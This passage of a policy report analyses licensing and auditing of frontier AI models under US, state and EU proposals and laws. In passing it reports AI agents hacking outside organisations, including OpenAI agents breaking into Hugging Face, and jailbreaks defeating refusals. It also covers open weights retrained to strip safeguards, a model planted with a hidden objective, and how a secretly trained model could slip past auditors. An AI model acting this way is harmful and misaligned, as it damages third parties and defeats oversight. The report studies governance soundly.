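An authority that is unsure about a model can approve it with conditions. In *Certified Safe*, a successful applicant receives a "deployment card" that states where and how it may use the model and how to keep the model safe. A card for the hospital model could require the company to check the identity of anyone who uses its security tools, keep the weights on its own servers and monitor for attacks. Jayapal would also require companies to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could order them to use.

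Conditions are only useful if the authority learns quickly when they fail. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened. Anthropic's June framework and Lieu's bill allow 15 days. Criminals who found a way around the hospital model's refusals could attack many hospitals in that time, before the government heard about it.

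The authority also has to decide which changes need a new audit. If every update needed one, a company that improved its model each week would never finish being audited. If only retraining counted, the company could connect an approved model to new tools without telling anyone. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a change in how the developer deploys the model calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include new features, new ways to fine-tune the model and the release of its weights. For the largest developers, officials can then demand an extra assessment. Verifiers must also report within seven days if new information undermines an earlier finding that the developer's precautions were adequate.

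This test is sensible because it is based on the risk rather than the amount of new code. But the developer is usually the first to apply it, and has an interest in calling a change minor. An authority could reduce that temptation by listing changes that always require a new audit, such as letting the model make payments or run programs on other people's computers.

### Withdrawal and appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order suspending a model after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order can cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access, and it lasts at most 45 days.

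The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The Secretary can issue a final order only after that decision and while the provisional order is still in force. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40 and the provisional order ends on day 45, which leaves five days to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts, and the model can return to the market.

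A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but must find each time that the danger still exists. A company can challenge a final order in federal court, where the judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the challenge. The company can also ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary may quickly dismiss a repeat request that offers nothing new, which makes it harder for developers to keep applying until somebody makes a mistake.

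These rules protect companies better than the improvised order against Fable 5 did. They also require the government to prove the danger again every 90 days, whereas a licence that expired every 90 days would require the developer to prove that its model was safe.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's involvement. If the company publishes the hospital model's weights and later loses its licence, it can stop offering the model and delete its own copies, but other people's copies will still work.

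The FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained in large part on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who has already downloaded the weights and works independently appears to fall outside it. Even a law that covered everyone with a copy would be hard to enforce, because officials wouldn't know who had one and many would live abroad.

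Publishing the weights also weakens the evidence in the safety case. The company argued that the hospital model refuses dangerous requests and that staff watch for misuse. People who download the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and no staff will be watching how they use it. Auditors therefore have to assess what a published model could do with its safeguards removed, and the hospital model would almost certainly fail that audit.

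An audit must be much more accurate if the model's weights will be published, because published weights are hard to recall. Suppose quick withdrawal would prevent 80% of the damage from an unsafe model that runs only on its developer's servers, reducing the loss from 1,000 units to 200. By the formula in the previous section, licensing then beats a ban if the audit catches more than 34% of unsafe models. For a published model the loss stays at 1,000, and the audit must catch about 87%. Publishing the weights should therefore require separate approval, ideally after the developer has run the model on its own servers for a while and learned how people misuse it. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, so even a licence for a hosted model should require good protection against theft.

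### One model under eight proposals

| Proposal and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Examiner | Power to block | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe*: research proposal | Planned training above a large compute threshold | Regulator | Regulator, before training and before release | No release until the regulator approves |
| Anthropic's June framework: company proposal | 10^25 operations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Independent evaluator | Agency or court, depending on the option | Risk report every six months |
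| Anthropic's draft bill: private draft | Frontier models from covered developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Federal judge, at the department's request | Evaluator reports imminent risk within 72 hours |
| OpenAI's framework: company proposal | Frontier models | Government, with third-party audits | None for the evaluator | None that can hold up a release |
| FRONTIER Act: introduced in the House | 10^26 operations; strictest duties for the largest developers | Licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Report at least every six months; provisional order lasts up to 45 days |
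| Warner's bill: introduced in the Senate | Dangerous capability | NSA | Fines for not handing over the model | Handover 21 days before release |
| Lieu's bill: in a House committee | $100 million training cost and $500 million in earnings | Homeland Security, after an incident | Homeland Security, by order | Incident report within 15 days |
| Jayapal's charter plan: not yet a bill | AI companies and high-risk systems | Government testing facilities | Federal authority, before release | No release until approval; charter renewed every 10 years |

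*Certified Safe* would keep the hospital model off the market if the regulator's list included attacks on hospitals. Jayapal's plan would do the same if officials classed the model as high-risk. In both cases, the company could fix the model and try again. Under Warner's bill, the NSA could use its 21 days to warn hospitals and help them fix their software, but the company could then release the model. Under OpenAI's framework, an evaluator could identify the danger but not stop the release. Lieu's bill would not apply in the model's first year, and after that, no one could order a shutdown until an incident had occurred.

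Anthropic's draft bill would leave the hospital model on sale, because a judge could halt a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* notes that a foreseeable risk of $900 million would not be enough. Under the draft, a judge who considered the danger imminent might be able to stop a model with a 5% chance of causing a $1.1 billion attack, which is an expected loss of $55 million. The judge could not stop a model with a 90% chance of causing a $900 million attack, even though the expected loss is $810 million.

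The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures and counts only the harm from a single incident, so ten separate attacks costing $900 million each would not meet the threshold, despite totaling $9 billion. Its verifiers also examine only catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so they might not have to report the danger to hospitals. The bill does leave other agencies free to use any powers they have over smaller dangers, whereas Anthropic's draft would stop every other federal agency from halting a model. Anthropic's June framework is less definite. It refers to "significant death, injury, or damage" but recommends following California's definition, which the draft bill closely mirrors.

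A high bar is defensible because suspending a major model would disrupt the work of many people who use it safely, and a low bar would give officials more excuses to punish a company for political reasons. But the FRONTIER Act applies the same bar to mild measures as to severe ones, so the Secretary could not even order the company to check the identity of people who use the hospital model's security tools. A better law would set a lower bar for narrow restrictions like this and keep the $1 billion bar for a complete shutdown.

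Congress is unlikely to pass any of these proposals in its current form. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a summary of planned changes on 19 November that would let states keep stricter laws. But the current text would still override state rules on audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January will lapse.

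Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump can still veto what they pass, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The record in the states also points to weaker rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law.

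## What do laws and governments require today?

Illinois is the only American state that will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor, but its law lets them release a model regardless of what the auditor finds. California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but do not require an audit. The European Union has a stricter law, though it has postponed the part that most resembles licensing. In the summer of 2026, US federal officials restricted one company's models and delayed another's under a policy they call voluntary.

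| Measure | Must there be an outside audit? | What does the auditor examine? | Does release depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Whether a large developer follows the Act and its own safety framework | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Nothing | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Whatever a developer chooses to have audited | No |
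| New York RAISE Act | No | Nothing | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For some; most providers assess themselves | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Compliance and systemic risk | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Unknown, since the framework is unpublished | Not by law |
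| White House Accord | Companies have promised one | The safety of the companies' AI | No |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. Each must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year.

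Under the statute, the auditor examines the company's conduct, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these as safety audits of frontier models. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and hold back any model that answers more than 20 correctly. The auditor would check that staff ran the test, recorded the true score and respected the limit. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether 20 is a safe limit or whether the questions cover the most dangerous steps. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, since a company could pass by following a lax framework but might fail for breaking one demanding promise.

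The audit could still uncover serious problems. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. A company whose safety team could not stop a launch would struggle to hide this from a competent auditor, and the public would learn of it, because the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act only requires the company to send state officials the redacted copy, and lets it withhold trade secrets even when they ask for more. The National Law Review incorrectly reports that officials receive the full version.

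The audit comes too late to affect most releases. A developer must publish a transparency report on each new model, but is allowed to publish it at the moment of release. The auditor reviews the company's past compliance once a year, and a company can release several models between audits. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks apart.

If the auditor finds a violation, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The attorney general can also sue a company that breaks its own framework, so a promise to hold back dangerous models has some legal force. But the company can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

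The Illinois Act would do little about the hospital model from the previous section. It uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), so the developer could leave the danger to hospitals out of its framework.

Summaries of the Act disagree about when it takes effect. The statute requires the framework and the audits from 1 January 2028, and the filing of company details from 1 January 2027. It sets no separate starting date for other duties, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 72 hours. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives 1 January 2027 for the Act as a whole, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) agrees that only the framework and the audits start in 2028. The National Law Review gives 2028 for incident reports and whistleblower protections too,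 but the statute doesn't support this. The confusion may come from late amendments, since The X Radio reported that lawmakers used them to move the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

### California and New York

Illinois modeled its framework on California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and implement a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule might soon be useless, whereas disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right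 starting point.

The law does not yet require anyone outside a company to confirm that its framework is adequate or that the company follows it. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high threshold for what companies must report, and that Newsom now wants it to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the hackings of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the state learns only of disasters, it will miss many of the warnings that disclosure is supposed to provide.

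Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting certain AI audits in California without registering with the state. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, auditors may not check their own earlier work, must keep their reports for at least ten years, and may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company in the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation, which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Neither law requires developers to hire either kind of auditor.

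Earlier versions of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), were much stronger. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from any that fell below their standards. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. That makes a lenient audit less valuable, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for any audit.

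On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought some of this work forward. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, officials must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The second deadline is a month before Illinois developers start to need auditors. Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether the law should put independent auditors inside AI laboratories, require outside verification of safety frameworks, and make developers build an emergency "kill switch". The order imposes none of these duties on developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown requirement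 in 2024.

California has regulated auditors before requiring audits. That order makes sense if the requirement follows, because requiring audits achieves little when anyone can claim to be an auditor. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects the requirement to follow and 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither state requires the annual audits that Illinois does, which the National Law Review calls the one critical way Illinois went further.

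### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a "conformity assessment" before selling them. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or mark exams. The assessment must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

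For most of these uses, however, the provider does the assessment itself. It has to show that its system meets the requirements, as it would under a licence, but it also decides whether the evidence is good enough. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems, chiefly when the provider hasn't fully applied official technical standards, and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An employer in Paris could therefore buy recruitment software that no independent auditor had examined.

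These rules do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider doesn't need approval before release, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

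The Commission has much stronger powers than the American state laws provide. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, whereas the maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation. The Act's definition of systemic risk also sets no minimum for casualties or dollar damage, so the Commission could act against the hospital model. But it would have to find the danger first, and people could use the model in the meantime.

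### What the US government did in 2026

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that President Trump's January 2025 order ended a plan for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' safety tests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began looking for a way to see such models early.

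On 2 June Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order stated that the relevant section did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, and told Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched off both models for all its customers. It objected that the jailbreak behind the order was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by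 hundreds of millions of people, and that models already on sale carried the same risks.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad release.

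Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. AP describes it as a voluntary agreement that leaves room for later regulation and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. A company that skipped its audit would not be breaking the law, though it would be breaking its commitment under the accord.

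### Is this licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now has such a system, in which the president decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank argues that OpenAI agreed to wait because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, reaches the same conclusion from the same two cases in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

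The administration says the framework is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The Center for American Progress calls the treatment of Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the June order, but this overstates the legal conflict. The clause in the order means only that one section doesn't create a power to license. It doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using its existing powers under export law. This distinction does little to help developers, because a company with no duty to ask permission may still lose its product for reasons it couldn't have known in advance.

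GPT-5.6 is the better example of a licence, because OpenAI had a model ready, waited for officials and launched once they agreed. The Fable 5 order was a recall, which a government can impose without a licensing system, as it does with dangerous cars. Neither case shows what would have happened if a company had refused a request and released its model anyway. OpenAI may have feared punishment, as the centre believes, or may have decided that a twelve-day delay was worth accepting to keep officials friendly. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the centre's, namely that in the summer of 2026 at least one leading developer behaved as if it needed permission.

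Both groups accept the government having the power to stop a model, and complain mainly that it uses this power without published rules. The centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. ARI wants a "clearly defined procedure" for pausing dangerous models.

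### What is lost without published criteria

A developer that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it. Almost every model has some jailbreak, so a useful rule would specify how much harm a jailbreak must make possible before the government acts, and whether it matters that rival models make the same harm possible. The government and Anthropic disagreed about these points. Without a published answer, nobody outside the government could judge which was right, and other companies couldn't learn from the case what to fix in their own models.

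Independent auditing also becomes impossible, because an auditor needs a stated standard to judge a system against. An outside expert could have measured how easily users got around Fable 5's guardrails, but could not have said whether the model passed.

Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor that the president's family had invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But it points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the company had some reason to wonder whether the June order was really about safety. Published criteria would protect the company, and would also protect an honest official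 from that suspicion.

Some close allied governments also lost access to Mythos overnight, when they were already using it to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, according to Just Security, the White House had issued a memorandum meant to stop suppliers from cutting off AI systems that American national security staff depended on. French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

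Some secrecy is justified. If the government had published the jailbreak, criminals could have used it. If test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass the test. But the government could disclose which dangers it tests for, how much risk it will accept and how a company can appeal, while keeping the questions secret.

### Does any US law make release depend on safety?

ARI claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier AI. It adds that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. A broader claim is that no US law yet requires an AI system to meet an external safety standard before release.

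Some AI systems in the United States already need government permission before they can be sold or used. Software that examines X-rays for signs of cancer is a medical device under federal law, and its maker generally needs the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. California requires a permit before a company can put driverless cars into service on public roads. These rules apply because of what the system is used for, so a developer can release a general-purpose chatbot without meeting them if it doesn't sell the chatbot as a medical device or as a driver for cars.

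The claim holds for frontier models as such, although Illinois comes close to an exception. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and contains nothing about whether the model is safe. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

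Export controls can take a frontier model off the market, as happened to Anthropic, but they don't set a safety standard that a developer can meet in advance to keep its model on sale. American law at the end of 2026 therefore allows the government to stop at least some frontier models, but doesn't require anyone to show that a frontier model is safe before its release.

### The new Congress

The Democrats who take over Congress in January mostly want to change this, but they have not agreed how. AP reported on 4 December that the leading ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch. Lawmakers were still divided over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take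 work from their own committees, according to Lau and colleagues.

Voters have given lawmakers a reason to act. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

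Democrats have large majorities, but not the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there.

Some Republicans in Congress might support such a bill. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members, and one of its three co-chairs is a Republican. But a bill may lose Republican support as it becomes stricter. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

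Owen Daniels of CSET suggested to AP that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. The president might sign a bill confined to those subjects, but it wouldn't require anyone to audit a frontier model. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits of all frontier developers, is more hopeful, partly because state laws are putting pressure on Congress. The next state requirements begin on 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect and large developers in Illinois must start filing their names and addresses.

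## What makes an audit trustworthy?

Once Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028, a favourable report may mean that the company is careful. It may also mean that the auditor examined the wrong things, saw only what the company chose to show, or hoped to be rehired the next year.

### The company, the model and the product

In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander and three colleagues divide auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines a company's procedures for designing, testing and managing its models. A model audit examines the model itself before release, including what it can do and where it fails. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as a chatbot that advises patients, in the setting where people use it. Mökander and his colleagues recommend combining all three because each leaves gaps on its own.

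A company can pass a governance audit even though its model would fail a model audit. Suppose its rules require staff to test whether each new model can break into a hospital's network and to hold back any model that succeeds. The staff run the test once, the model fails to break in, and the company releases it. But if the model succeeds in one attempt out of 50, a criminal who lets it try 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting in. The governance auditor would correctly report that the company had followed its rules, and only someone who tested the model more thoroughly would find the danger.

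A model can also pass an audit while the company remains dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for wrongly judging a whole company from one part of it. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public chatbot and never see an internal model with fewer restrictions. The company might later connect the approved model to a new tool, or combine several safe components into an unsafe system. It might also protect its public service well but guard the model's weights badly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

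Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its governance, its models and how it uses its computing hardware. Product audits would still be necessary, but they depend on these other checks. Someone auditing the patient chatbot can check how it answers a frightened patient, but usually can't see how another company trained the underlying model.

### What more access reveals

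An auditor with "black-box" access can send a model questions and read the answers, much as a customer can. The auditor can find faults this way, but can rarely show that the model has none, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that serious audits need more than black-box access.

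"Grey-box" access also gives an auditor part of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The auditor can use these probabilities to see whether a model that refused a dangerous request came close to answering it. An auditor with "white-box" access has the model's weights, and can calculate rather than guess which changes to a question are most likely to defeat the model's refusals. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether a dangerous ability is missing or only suppressed.

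Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, technical documents and the company's own test results. Training data might show that the model had already seen the test questions, which would make a good score mean little. When researchers at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model in 2025, only the teams with access to its weights and training data found it. Brundage and colleagues would add decision records and interviews with staff, which could reveal problems that no test of the model could, such as managers approving a release before the test results came in.

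Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets by accident or pass them to a competitor that hires the same auditor. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and computers, or by dividing the work so that few people see the most sensitive material. Software can also run a test without showing the weights to the auditor or the questions to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

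Experts disagree about whether auditors should run the tests themselves. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) prefer the company to run them and the auditor to check the evidence, because they argue that auditors who do the testing may be unable to judge their own work impartially. All of them have worked for BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits. Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to choose their own tests and measures. Their argument is stronger for frontier models, where the main doubt is usually whether the company's tests are good enough. Checking the company's work makes more sense when a law already specifies exactly what to measure.

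### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in access and effort, Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state which of four assurance levels the audit meets. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they would benefit if the proposal were adopted. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
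|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| Moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; safety cases, decision records and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
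| Very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

If a company secretly trained a version of its model without safeguards and used it internally, an audit at the limited level would probably never discover this, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The audit could still find that the public model writes working attack code in standard tests, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policies.

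At the moderate level, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that customers are using the same model it examined. Such an audit could catch careless work, or a company that reported only its best results. But the auditor examines only a sample and assumes that the company isn't trying to deceive it, so it could still miss the secret model.

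An auditor at the high level may examine any part of the company and tracks how it uses its computing power. A large secret training run would leave a gap in those records unless the company had tampered with the monitoring, but a small run might not leave one.

At the very high level, auditors would assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several separate teams would inspect the hardware, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to whistleblowers to try to find even small hidden runs. Brundage and colleagues compare this to checking compliance with an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI.

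Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited audit level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, so money is a weak excuse for refusing one. They considered the high level very difficult and the very high level infeasible when they wrote, and their dates for both assume large investments soon. Regulators therefore can't yet get an audit that rules out deliberate deception.

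The levels also describe effort rather than accuracy. Nobody has measured what share of unsafe systems an audit at each level would catch.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to report good news. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the company, or has one with strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but that this rule alone isn't enough. An auditor on a fixed fee may still fear losing next year's contract if it reports problems.

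*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence, from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required the plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers studied 473 plants for two years. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

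Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies returned to some plants without warning to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters.

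A conflict of interest like this could matter a lot for licensing. Even if every plant the old auditors reported was really over the limit, they caught only 7 of every 59 violators, or about 12%. In the earlier example with 2,000 AI systems, an audit has to catch about 87% of unsafe systems before licensing beats a ban. With an audit that caught only 12%, society would lose about 36 units per system, even if the audit never refused a safe system. That is barely better than releasing everything without an audit. If the Gujarat reforms cut that audit's misses by 80%, it would catch about 82%, still short of the 87% needed.

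Illinois AI developers will also choose and pay their auditors, so similar incentives apply. The remedy fits AI less well, because an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get a comparable number, but two good auditors can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, and a regulator that could punish the plants they reported. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so a government that copied only one of these changes couldn't count on the same result.

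### Boeing and the FAA

*Certified Safe* takes the FAA as its model. The FAA lets certain employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because the makers have far more engineers and know their aircraft better. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

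Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much certification work to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did this work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

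Boeing's design change illustrates why an AI developer should have to tell its auditor when it changes an approved system. The FAA's delegation to Boeing's employees most resembles the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, under which most providers will assess their own systems. The EU rules are weaker in one respect, because Boeing's employees had a formal duty to the FAA. An outside auditor in Illinois would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but would still depend on what the developer disclosed.

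The FAA had detailed standards and decades of accident investigations to draw on, and delegation still failed. AI regulators have much less to check a company's judgement against. But if they refused all help from developers, they would have too few people who understand the systems. A safer arrangement would have the company's experts explain the system but leave the decision to people the company can't promote or dismiss.

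### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of some software used to screen job applicants since 2023. An independent auditor must check the software for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

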